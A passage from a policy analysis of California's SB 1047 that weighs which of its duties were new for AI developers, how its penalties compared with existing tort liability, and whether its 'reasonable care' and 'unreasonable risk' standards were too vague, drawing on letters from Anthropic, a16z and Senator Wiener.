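Much of the disagreement about step 2 comes from counting two kinds of duty together. Some duties require new conduct from the developer, and others require new proof of what it already does. For example, testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is conduct, while giving an auditor the records of that test is proof.

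The requirements for audits, signed statements and test records would mostly have made companies prove what they did in new ways. Companies already had internal versions of some of these. Anthropic's policy made one staff member responsible for carrying it out and required a quarterly report to the board on any shortcomings. OpenAI's framework called for monthly risk reports to the company's leadership and board. SB 1047 would have required a yearly report to the Attorney General, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

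The customer checks and the testing for heavier retraining were new. The whistleblower rules also required some new practices, because developers would have had to set up an anonymous channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. Incident reporting was partly new. A developer that already investigated security breaches would have had to decide much faster whether a breach raised the risk of a critical harm, and then tell the state.

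An audit would have given outsiders better evidence of developers' safety practices than the little they had. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the public and lawmakers "have no way to verify adherence" to companies' safety plans. If so, they could not fully verify step 1 of the argument either. Supporters who said that developers already tested their models were relying largely on the developers' word.

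Requiring developers to prove that they follow a safety practice can change the practice. The bill required a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. In July, Anthropic had compared such plans to "wet clay" because companies were still learning what worked. It warned that requiring precise, repeatable test procedures too early could lock the industry into poor ones. A developer might keep using an outdated test because the test was written into its plan.

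The final text partly answered this objection. The June version had required the plan, written before training, to describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The August amendments instead required that detail in the records of tests the developer had run, and only "as and when reasonably possible". A developer could also change its plan, as long as it published the new version within 30 days of a significant change. These amendments much reduced the danger of locking in bad tests, though an auditor would still have had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

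### A developer with no outside auditor

Consider an imaginary developer that begins training a covered model in early 2026. It has published a safety framework, protects its model weights and tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. It has never hired an outside auditor. If SB 1047 had become law, the developer would have had to add the following:

1. Before training, it would have revised its framework so that an outsider could check each requirement. It would have added the conditions for a full shutdown, put senior staff in charge of compliance, published the plan with sensitive parts removed and sent a copy to the Attorney General.
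2. Before release, it would have run its usual tests, with more attention to retrained copies, and recorded them in detail. It would have kept the records for as long as the model was available and five years more. For a model on sale for three years, that means eight years.
3. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer would have signed a statement to the Attorney General. The statement would have assessed what critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety plan was not enough, and explained how the officer had checked compliance.
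4. Every year, it would have hired an auditor, opened its unredacted files and published a version of the auditor's report. Anthropic's reading was that a developer did not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.
5. If its staff had discovered at noon on a Monday that an intruder had stolen the model's weights, it would have had until noon on Thursday to tell the Attorney General.

The developer would also have had to set up the whistleblower channel and tell employees about their rights. Its tests for dangerous capabilities, the most technical part of the work, might have changed little. Lawyers, compliance staff and the auditor would have done most of the added work.

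Finding an auditor might have been the hardest part. The bill required audits from January 2026 but gave the state until January 2027 to issue rules for them. Until then, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" in a field with few established practices. OpenAI's framework had attached a condition to its example of an audit before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

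### Which companies already did it

For OpenAI and Anthropic, step 2 is mostly true of the safety practices but mostly false of the outside checks. Much the same is true of Google DeepMind, except that its framework was not yet fully in effect. Saunders and Kokotajlo were therefore roughly right to name proof and accountability as the main difference. Wiener's claim that the bill held the large labs to what they had already committed to doing fits the testing he had in mind, but it was too strong because it leaves out the audits, the signed statements and the 72-hour deadline.

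The claim is weaker for Meta and xAI. Both had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but neither had done so by August 2024. Meta was one of the seven companies that first made the White House promises on testing and security, but xAI was not. On paper, xAI would have had to add more to its existing practices than OpenAI to comply with the bill, although xAI's owner supported it and OpenAI opposed it.

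Signing a public commitment was also an imperfect guide to practice because a company could have a safety framework without signing. Magic had published one but was not among the sixteen companies that signed commitments at Seoul. But a new developer with neither a framework nor public commitments might have found almost every duty in the bill new, and the bill would have applied to it in full if it trained a covered model.

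## The liability objection

A developer that tests its models faithfully may still miss a danger, and its staff may skip a test. Under a voluntary framework, the company decides what to do about such a failure, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General sue the company. How much that would have changed depends on what the victims of an AI system could already sue for.

### Liability under existing law

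American tort law requires almost everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company that fails to do so is negligent and owes compensation for the harm that results. Three days after the Senate passed SB 1047, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that frontier developers already had "considerable liability exposure" under these rules. In one of their examples, researchers test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property around the world, and the owners sue the company for taking too few precautions.

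Victims of deliberate misuse would have a harder case. If a criminal uses a released model to write the worm, the criminal's act comes between the release and the damage. Courts tend to excuse a company that could not have foreseen such misuse. Frontier developers would have trouble claiming that they could not, since their own safety frameworks warn of misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues thought that states might differ over AI in the same way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a developer could escape liability if a user defeated its safeguards with a sophisticated attack, but not if the safeguards were weak. Foreseeability is also a problem when nobody misuses the model, because AI systems can act in ways their developers neither programmed nor entirely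 foresaw, as Herbosch points out in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025).

Product liability law can be stricter than negligence law, because a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. It is uncertain whether this law applies to AI models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to developers. Even if courts decide that models are products, product liability may not cover harm from a model that was stolen or used only internally, since the company never sold it.

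Courts have begun to hear negligence and product claims against AI companies. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen suits against OpenAI, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, including one over a chatbot's alleged part in a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one of the suits against Character Technologies, and in early 2026 the parties agreed to settle it. California also passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused. The suits show that developers can face trial, but none concerns a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 addressed, so they don't show how a court would treat one.

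### Wiener's claim and the reply from a16z

Wiener relied on this existing exposure in his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called SB 1047's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law" because only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only over the largest models.

He was right about who could sue, but his comparison was misleading, because the bill would have added to existing liability without replacing any of it. The California Legislature wrote that the bill's duties were "cumulative" with those in other laws. SB 1047 might even have helped private victims who could not sue under it, by letting them cite a violation in an ordinary negligence suit. When a company breaks a law meant to prevent a certain kind of harm, and that harm follows, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive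 evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain.

Andreessen Horowitz answered in August that existing liability was narrower than Wiener made it sound, because a contract between the developer and the user usually governs the use of software. The firm quoted a California Supreme Court decision, Sheen v. Wells Fargo, on how contracts can bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury or property damage. This argument is strong against a claim by a customer whose business loses money when a model fails, but weak against claims by people whom a terrorist has infected with a virus designed with a model's help, since they were physically harmed and never signed a contract with the developer.

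The firm's point about economic loss is stronger for some cyberattacks. An attack that stops payments across the state for a week might cost businesses a great deal of money without damaging any equipment. Negligence law allows claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so the businesses might recover little. SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not require the damage from a cyberattack to be physical. The Attorney General could also have sought damages to compensate for the loss and punitive damages to punish the defendant.

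The bill would also have weakened the contracts by voiding any term that made customers take on a developer's liability for violating the bill. Courts would have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if their corporate group had unreasonably arranged its structure to avoid paying and this would have frustrated the state's claim. So a16z was right that SB 1047 would have created new civil liability.

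The firm put most weight on three of the bill's provisions:

- State penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.
- Orders to shut down or delete a model.
- Yearly certifications that a senior officer would have to sign under penalty of perjury.

### The penalty for a 100-million-dollar model

The developer of a model trained with 100 million dollars' worth of computing, right at the bill's cost threshold, could have owed up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million each for a second and third, or 70 million in total. The bill capped the total penalty for related violations by auditors and computing cluster operators at 10 million dollars, but it set no such cap for developers. It also left unclear whether a developer that skipped a required test, and so had no record of it, had committed one violation or two.

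These sums are large, but they are small next to the damages in a catastrophe. Suppose the same model caused 500 million dollars of property damage, the smallest amount that could count as a critical harm. A developer found negligent could already have owed the victims the full 500 million, and the maximum penalty for a first violation would have added 2 percent to that.

The penalty would have mattered most if nobody had been harmed, because the developer would then have owed nothing under tort law. Only some versions of the bill let the state impose it in such a case. The version that a16z criticized, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* as amended on 3 July, allowed the penalty for any violation from 2026 onward, so a developer with a safe model but an incomplete safety plan could have owed up to 10 million dollars.

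Two days before that version appeared, Wiener claimed in his July letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The penalty clause contained no such condition in the July text or in the wording it replaced. Even the final bill did not require a catastrophe, since property damage of any size or an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a penalty.

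### The August amendments

Several of a16z's complaints apply to the July text but not to the version that reached the governor. The last two rows below cover provisions that the firm did not mention in its letter.

| Provision | Text of 3 July | Text sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties without harm | Yes | No, only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Shutdown or deletion orders | Yes, but only after harm or with an imminent threat | Not named, though courts could still issue injunctions |
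| Sworn certifications | Yes | No, a signed statement instead |
| Damages payable to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on contracts that shift liability | Yes | Yes |

The dispute over perjury was partly about what the word meant. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that perjury requires an intentional lie, so an honest prediction that turned out wrong would not count. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" but kept its objection. An officer would have had to swear to the size of the harms a model might cause and to the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them. Since nobody can state these precisely, the firm expected officers to fear prosecution for leaving something out. A nervous executive might plausibly react this way, but that fear is weak evidence about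 who would go to prison.

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained the removal of the perjury clause. Calvin wrote that the amended bill imposed no new criminal liability and that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would apply to the statements.

a16z's complaint about shutdown orders was overstated from the start. The firm warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General ordered its developer to shut it down. Its letter did not mention that, under the July text, only a court could give that order, and only for a model that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

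In July the bill let the state seek penalties before any harm but required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction. The amendments reversed this. Calvin said the change brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". Anthropic found the state's remaining power much narrower than before but still "a vector for overreach", because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before anything had gone wrong.

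### When a safety plan becomes evidence

The objection concerns evidence as well as penalties. Once a safety practice can be used as evidence in court, a company has to consider how a jury will see it after a disaster.

Juries in negligence cases often hear about industry customs. A company that ignores its industry's safety standards gives the victim strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, but a company that follows them can still be found negligent. The classic American case is The T.J. Hooper, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could pick up the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied one, but the court still found the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption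 of new and available devices".

A frontier developer therefore cannot rely on its rivals' skipping the same test as a defense. SB 1047 similarly directed courts to treat any comparison with other companies' protocols as "relevant but not conclusive".

In court, a company's own plan can be more damaging than its industry's customs. Suppose a developer publishes a protocol promising that biologists will test every new version of its model. They test the first version, but the company is running late and releases the second without testing it, and a terrorist uses the second to make a weapon. The victims' lawyers can read the company's promise to the jury, whereas without the protocol they would need experts to persuade the jury that a careful company would have tested the second version. A company that had kept the promise could cite the protocol in its defense.

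Much of this would be possible without SB 1047. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts would probably consider what developers actually do, whether the evidence comes from public documents, audits or subpoenas. It partly relies on the voluntary White House commitments to show what careful developers do. The companies that made them had named the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as an example of where shared standards could come from. On this reading, the accepted standard already includes documented tests and a plan to halt dangerous systems, and a company that falls short may be negligent. If that is right, future plaintiffs could already cite the voluntary commitments.

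### Would developers promise less?

If a company's promise can be used as evidence against it, its lawyers may want to remove the promise. Suppose a company increases the effective compute behind a model sixteenfold. It must run four rounds of tests if it has promised to test at every doubling, but only two if it has promised to test at every fourfold increase. Under the stricter promise, the company has twice as many chances to miss a test, and SB 1047 would have legally required it to follow its plan as written.

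Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of tort suits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that looks for a danger and finds it has created a record that a victim's lawyer may later use. Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and does not measure what developers have done, but the argument is serious because the public depends largely on developers to discover these risks.

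But this objection works better against relying on tort law alone than against SB 1047. Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested that legislatures could correct the problem by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or by treating such work as evidence of care. The bill did much of both. It required developers to test their models and keep the results, and it required courts to consider the quality of a developer's investigation. A developer that stopped looking for dangers would have broken the law, and one with a weaker plan than its rivals would have looked worse in court.

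The bill would have done less to protect promises that went beyond its requirements. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped rating its models for persuasion without breaking the bill's rules on testing. The developers might also have weakened their plans together, so that none looked worse than the others. The T.J. Hooper would have allowed a court to find the whole industry careless, but only after someone had been hurt and had sued.

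Companies might also have warned of more risks in their yearly compliance papers, even while promising less in their plans. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the lists less useful. The firm cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point analysts make worse decisions as companies disclose more. Removing the perjury clause reduced the pressure to write such lists, but companies would still have had some reason to write them.

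### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic proposed a way to keep liability without having the state decide what a good safety plan contains. Its letter of July 2024 called this a "deterrence model", and it had three parts:

1. Every company that developed a model costing more than 100 million dollars to train would have to write and publish a safety plan. The company would decide what was in it and could revise it as it learned.
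2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty. It could act against a company that had no plan, did not publish or carry out its plan, or made materially false statements about it. It could also act against an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.
3. After a catastrophe, a court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its plan. If the plan had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

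The third part was the core of the proposal. Anthropic explained it by comparing an AI model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court will blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Published plans would be a public record of what each company thought reasonable care required.

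Anthropic therefore wanted companies' plans to become evidence. It also accepted more responsibility for what users do than existing law clearly imposes. It opposed enforcing the plans' contents before any harm occurred, because it thought state officials might be wrong about which measures worked. It asked for the removal of the Frontier Model Division and of all references to perjury and criminal penalties. It also suggested that, instead of deleting a dangerous model, the developer would destroy all but a few copies and keep those under heavy security.

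Anthropic also saw an advantage in letting honest skeptics about catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". But if the skeptics were wrong, other people would suffer much of the harm.

The August amendments adopted much of the proposal, including the use of a plan's quality as evidence. They also kept the state's power to seek injunctions and the compulsory audits, both of which worried Anthropic. In its August letter, Anthropic noted that a state agency would set binding rules for the auditors, who would judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. The agency might have used those rules to influence the plans indirectly.

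### When a company cannot pay

Tort law is a limited deterrent because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, it gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its resources.

A formula some scholars use to define negligence can illustrate the problem. Under its usual form, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. A $100 million precaution would halve that chance.

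- For society, the precaution is worth half a percent of 200 billion dollars, which is 1 billion. It costs a tenth of that, so leaving it out is negligent.
- For the company, which can lose no more than 10 billion dollars, the precaution is worth half a percent of 10 billion, which is 50 million. It costs twice that, so the company saves money by leaving it out.

The company in this example would probably lose in court, but the threat of losing would not have changed its decision. Its managers might buy the precaution anyway, but out of conscience or concern for their reputation rather than because of liability. Richer developers could pay for larger disasters, but a pandemic could cost more than any of them has.

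Timing is another weakness, since a court can award money to the families of people who have died but cannot undo the deaths. Tort cases can also take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and companies settle most of them, so other developers would learn slowly what the courts expected. A victim may not know that AI was involved, because a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank password is unlikely to tell them.

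Liability also does the least to restrain overconfident companies, because a developer that is sure its model is harmless will not much fear a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that judge them safest, however mistaken they are.

Anthropic's proposal partly addressed the timing problem by letting the state act against an imminent catastrophe. But the state would first have had to find out about the danger, and without a Frontier Model Division it would have depended heavily on what companies published and reported, and on what their employees were willing to reveal.

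Some proposals would strengthen liability instead. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* recommends strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove negligence, and wider use of punitive damages. These changes would make it easier for victims to win and increase what developers owe when they lose, but they would not help victims collect from a bankrupt company. Compulsory insurance might, although insurers usually limit what they will pay. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best basis for suits against developers, but still calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" if it stands alone. He wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks, which is closer to SB 1047's audits than to Anthropic's proposal.

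### Whether a sincere developer could object

A developer that intended to keep testing had good reason to object to the July text. The company could have owed 10 million dollars for a harmless mistake by its staff in a new and unsettled field, and one of its officers would have had to swear to forecasts that nobody knew how to make. A voluntary framework carried neither risk, so an honest company could keep its framework and oppose the bill without contradicting itself.

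The final text exposed such a company to much less risk. The company would have paid a penalty only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and in a catastrophe that penalty would have been far smaller than the damages it could already owe under tort law. It would still have faced injunctions and the risk that a jury would judge its plan with hindsight. Disputes over what "reasonable" means would have made that risk harder to estimate.

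A sincere company could also have complained that the bill offered it no protection in return, since a developer could have obeyed every provision and still lost a negligence suit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving developers protection from tort suits over their users' misuse if they accept private oversight. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that such a developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A company could rationally want such protection, but it would leave more victims without compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that it reduces a company's incentive to do more than the rules require.

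A general fear of lawsuits was a weaker reason to oppose the bill, because most of the legal risk came from tort law and would remain after a veto. Anthropic faced the same risk and concluded in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. By then the legislature had removed the perjury clause and the penalties for harmless violations, so a company could no longer cite either as a reason for a veto.

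## The objection that the standards were vague

Much of a developer's legal risk under SB 1047 would have depended on how courts interpreted a few phrases, such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care". Critics who called these phrases vague had different concerns. Andreessen Horowitz complained that a company could not tell in advance what the bill prohibited. Anthropic was more worried that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, and that a law might commit the industry to bad ones.

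### The disputed phrases

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced the strict-sounding test for exempting harmless models with "reasonable assurance", the standard the bill already set for safety plans. The bill said only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill gave no guidance on anything short of certainty. A developer that was 90 percent sure its model was harmless could not tell from the text whether that was enough.

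Opponents often described the duty as a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists claims that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, a requirement the definition ruled out. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still wrote of "unrealistic guarantees" on 6 September, two weeks after the legislature had dropped the disputed wording.

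Its replacement was "reasonable care". Calvin, speaking for the bill's sponsor, explained that models can behave in unexpected ways, that developers could not foresee every harm, and that reasonable care was the most common standard in tort law. The change also shifted the focus from results to the developer's conduct. A developer that runs every test specialists recommend and gets inconclusive results has been careful, but it cannot offer much assurance. Brookings expected the new standard to be less rigorous on safety but to provide more legal certainty, since courts had applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years.

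The final text lists factors for a court to weigh but does not define reasonable care. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out its use to cause a critical harm. Under ordinary negligence law, such a release can be reasonable. Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024) had assured developers that they did not have to eliminate the risk, which would be impossible.

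The negligence formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents, shows what the phrase could mean in practice. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected loss is 10 million dollars. A developer would be careless under the formula if it refused to spend 2 million dollars to remove the risk, but not if it refused to spend 50 million. The formula is hard to apply because no test available in 2024 could measure the probability with any precision.

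The "unreasonable risk" standard had the most drastic effect, because a developer could not release a model that posed such a risk. The phrase became central in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote a text that had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms". A model that can design a deadly virus has a hazardous capability whatever its safeguards, but the risk may be acceptable if the safeguards keep almost everyone from using that capability. The committee also replaced the requirement to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which its analyst, citing a dictionary definition, thought might only require developers to try.

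The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters circulated, described an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This describes the law fairly but gives an engineer little guidance.

"Materially enable" concerned how much a model had to contribute before a harm counted. The June text covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee's analyst pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the wording with an exception for publicly accessible information, which left "enabled" with no indication of degree. In August the legislature added "materially". As Calvin explained it, a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

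In their summary, the supporters expected judges to ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions. That test works for easy cases but is harder to apply when a model only speeds up an attack. Suppose a group needs two years to make a weapon and a model cuts that to one. Without the model, the attack might still have happened, but the police would have had another year to find the group. A court would have had to decide whether that year was material.

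### Whether a company could know what the bill prohibited

Andreessen Horowitz relied on the constitutional principle that a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids or requires. The firm conceded that courts could clarify the phrases over time, but argued that until they did, uncertainty would discourage developers at the technology's most critical stage. It also objected that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence" and might therefore cover ordinary tools. This example was weak because, as Wiener had already pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, the bill applied only to models above its computing and cost thresholds, and ordinary software falls far below them.

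Wiener replied mainly that negligence law has always used open standards. In his open letter, he called the existing duty of reasonable care "an extremely broad and vague standard" and argued that the bill made it more specific.

He was right that the bill added detail, but it would also have put the standard to a new use. A jury in a negligence case applies the standard after an injury has occurred. Drivers, for example, owe reasonable care, but they do not have to hire an inspector each year to confirm that they have taken it. Under SB 1047, developers and auditors would have had to apply the same standard every year to models that had caused no injury, which was part of Anthropic's remaining worry about the audits.

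Andreessen Horowitz itself described vagueness as a particular problem in laws with criminal penalties. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, which weakened the constitutional argument somewhat.

In his July letter, Wiener also invited anyone who found the language unclear to "suggest alternative language". A month later, Andreessen Horowitz criticized "reasonable assurance" without proposing a substitute. Anthropic proposed a long list of changes, and the legislature adopted many of them. However, it kept the catch-all in the definition of critical harm for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which Anthropic considered vague and had asked it to delete.

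The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. It covered such a campaign only if the damage was on the scale of the other critical harms, at least 500 million dollars or mass casualties. The Chamber also told Newsom that no amendment could clarify a bill that was "broken at its core", which suggests that the wording was not its main objection.

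### Whether anyone knew what worked

Open-ended standards work best in established fields, where experts can fill them in. If a bridge collapses, engineers can tell the court what a careful designer would have calculated. Anthropic argued that AI safety was not yet at that stage, because the field's best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren described the field's standards, benchmarks and evaluations as "significantly underdeveloped". She wrote that no standardized evaluation could confirm with confidence that a model was able to cause a critical harm. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) likewise called the technology "still in its infancy".

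Lofgren added that the bill required companies to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist. This was out of date. An earlier draft had told developers to "implement all covered guidance", but by July they only had to consider it. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) cites the Seoul commitments and a detailed draft on managing the misuse of AI models, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just issued. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters to House Democrats, also says that NIST's guidance existed and that the bill did not make it compulsory. Even the California Chamber of Commerce implied that there were standards to build on when it suggested in September that a future California law might use NIST's new ones.

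Draft guidance can advise developers to measure how much a model helps someone trying to build a weapon, but leave open which experiment measures this best and how much help is too much. The critics were right that there was not enough expert consensus in 2024 to define "unreasonable risk" as a number.

Lofgren concluded from this that the legislature should set the bill aside for further study. Anthropic thought lawmakers could already require a safety plan, though it was too early to prescribe the contents. In August it even counted the immaturity of the field as a partial argument for the bill, because the bill would give companies a reason to invest in the missing science. Wiener told Lofgren that if lawmakers waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never enact anything. That is a good answer to someone who wants to postpone all legislation, but it does not address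 Anthropic's position that the law should leave the methods open.

### The risk of freezing today's methods

Precise wording also has risks. Suppose a 2024 statute had required every developer to give its models a fixed exam of 200 virology questions and prohibited the release of any model that scored above 80 percent. Later models might score above 80 percent just by knowing the textbooks, and the law would prohibit their release even though they posed little danger. Another model might score lower but be very good at guiding a beginner through laboratory work, which the exam did not cover. Developers would have to keep giving the exam until the legislature changed the law.

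The August amendments reduced this danger by requiring companies to provide the details of their tests before release instead of before training. Training could take several months, as Anthropic had pointed out, so a company would have had to choose tests for a model it had not yet seen. Calvin added that testing can be iterative, with one result leading to the next test.

Wiener had left some of the wording open for this reason, writing in May that the bill avoided detailed requirements "that might quickly go out of date". The complaints about fair notice and freezing therefore called for opposite changes to the bill. Naming the exact tests and passing scores would have given Andreessen Horowitz more certainty, but Anthropic would have had more reason to worry.

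Open wording does not entirely remove the danger that the law will entrench existing methods. The California Legislature wanted courts to compare developers' plans, so a company with a new and better method might also keep the old one because its rivals used it. An auditor without settled standards might find a familiar test easier to approve.

### A rule, a standard and a self-written plan

A law can set a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, or an open standard, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed. It can also require each driver to write, publish and follow a speed policy. This third approach would be strange on a highway, but it makes more sense for a new technology that the companies understand better than the state does.

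| | Precise rule | Open standard | Self-written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | The legislature or an agency, in advance | A court or auditor, often afterwards | The developer, in advance |
| Main strength | Everyone knows the limit | It can take account of new evidence | The developer can use what it knows and revise the plan |
| Main weakness | It may go out of date | Nobody is sure of the answer until a court gives one | The developer may promise very little |

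SB 1047 combined precise rules, self-written plans and open standards. The precise rules set such things as the size of a covered model and the deadline for reporting an incident. Developers would have written their own safety plans and chosen their own methods, but the plans would have had to meet an open standard of reasonable care, and a ban on unreasonable risk would have applied whatever the plans contained. Anthropic's July proposal would have relied mostly on the self-written plans until a catastrophe occurred.

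To compare them, suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Friday. On Tuesday, its testers report on an experiment in which 40 biology students tried to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Of the 20 students who used the model, 7 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 20 who worked without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about one time in four, so the result is only a weak warning.

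Suppose a precise rule prohibits release if a model raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. The rate rose 15 points, from 20 percent to 35 percent, so the developer may release the model on Friday. Both the company and the state can tell that the release is allowed. But if one more student in the group with the model had succeeded, the rule would have prohibited it, and an experiment this small cannot support so fine a distinction.

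Under an open standard, the developer has to ask what a careful company would do. Such a company would probably repeat the experiment with more people, or restrict the model's answers on biology in the meantime, because a two-week delay is minor compared with an epidemic. So the standard, though vague, is fairly clear in this case. It would be less useful if the second experiment were also inconclusive, because the developer would then have to guess how much doubt a court would tolerate.

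Under a self-written plan, the answer depends on what the developer wrote before Tuesday. If it promised that outside biologists would review any sign of increased risk, it has to call them in before the launch, and the state can enforce that promise. If it promised only to hold back models that gave "substantial" help, it can probably release this one.

The developer might also be tempted to rewrite the plan on Wednesday. SB 1047 would have required the plan to describe the procedure for changing it, and the duty of reasonable care would still have applied to a weaker version. A law that relied only on developers' own plans would need another way to discourage convenient last-minute changes.

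### Adequate tests without a written standard

A developer that calls its testing adequate implies that some standard of adequacy exists. If the same developer tells a legislature that nobody can write such a standard down, it seems to contradict itself.

Both statements can be true when a model is far from dangerous. A doctor can be sure that a patient with a mild cold can go home, even if the doctor couldn't write a rule that covers every patient. Similarly, a developer whose model fails the easiest tests of dangerous capabilities can reasonably call it safe without knowing exactly where the danger begins. That judgment becomes harder as models improve, because the developer has to decide how close to the limit is too close. A company may also mean only that its tests are the best available, which can be true without any agreed standard. But that is a claim about effort, and the best available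 tests may still not be good enough.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could less easily argue that no standard could be written, because they had promised to name their own risk thresholds, even if some later worded them loosely. They could still consistently oppose a threshold fixed by statute, because a company can revise its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But that is a poor reason to oppose a law requiring companies to publish and follow their own thresholds, so their objection to vague standards mostly supports a law based on self-written plans. Andreessen Horowitz had made no promises about testing, so it could raise the objection without contradicting an earlier commitment.

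Wiener faced a milder version of this objection. In his open letter, he wrote that companies' existing testing "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047", so he must have thought the requirements were clear enough to judge that. But a senator's opinion of his own bill would not have bound a court, so a cautious company could not have relied on it.

### How long "too early" lasts

In its August letter, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules, of the kind that work in the aerospace and automobile industries, might make sense in as little as two to three years (between August 2026 and August 2027) if best practices were better established by then. But in the same letter it warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. By these estimates, serious misuse could become possible up to two years before anyone knew enough to write detailed rules.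 In the meantime, Anthropic favored "very adaptable regulation", for example a law that required a safety process without prescribing what was in it.

California did much the same in 2025. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence of risk "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". SB 53 did not prescribe particular standards. According to the committee's analysis, developers would explain their own approach. The legislature thus chose to legislate even though it accepted that it was too early to dictate methods.

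*California SB 53* (2025) still uses open-ended phrases. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the words "foreseeable and material risk" and excludes some harms to which a model "did not materially contribute". Anthropic had complained about vagueness but endorsed the bill anyway, so such wording alone was not enough to make a law unacceptable to it.

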